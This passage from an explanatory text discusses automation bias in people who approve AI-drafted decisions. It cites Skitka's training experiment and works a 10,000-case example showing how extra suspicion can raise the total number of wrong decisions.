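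Knowing about automation bias can help people resist wrong advice. In Skitka's experiment, however, teaching students about the two kinds of error reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors. An official can know about the bias and still not know which draft is wrong or have time to read the file.

It could also make her more suspicious of the AI's correct answers. Suppose a training course leads the approver in the 10,000-case example to catch 30% of the AI's errors instead of 20%, but also to overturn 2% of its correct answers instead of 1%. She would leave 540 wrong decisions, compared with 495 before the course and 500 if the office had used the AI alone.
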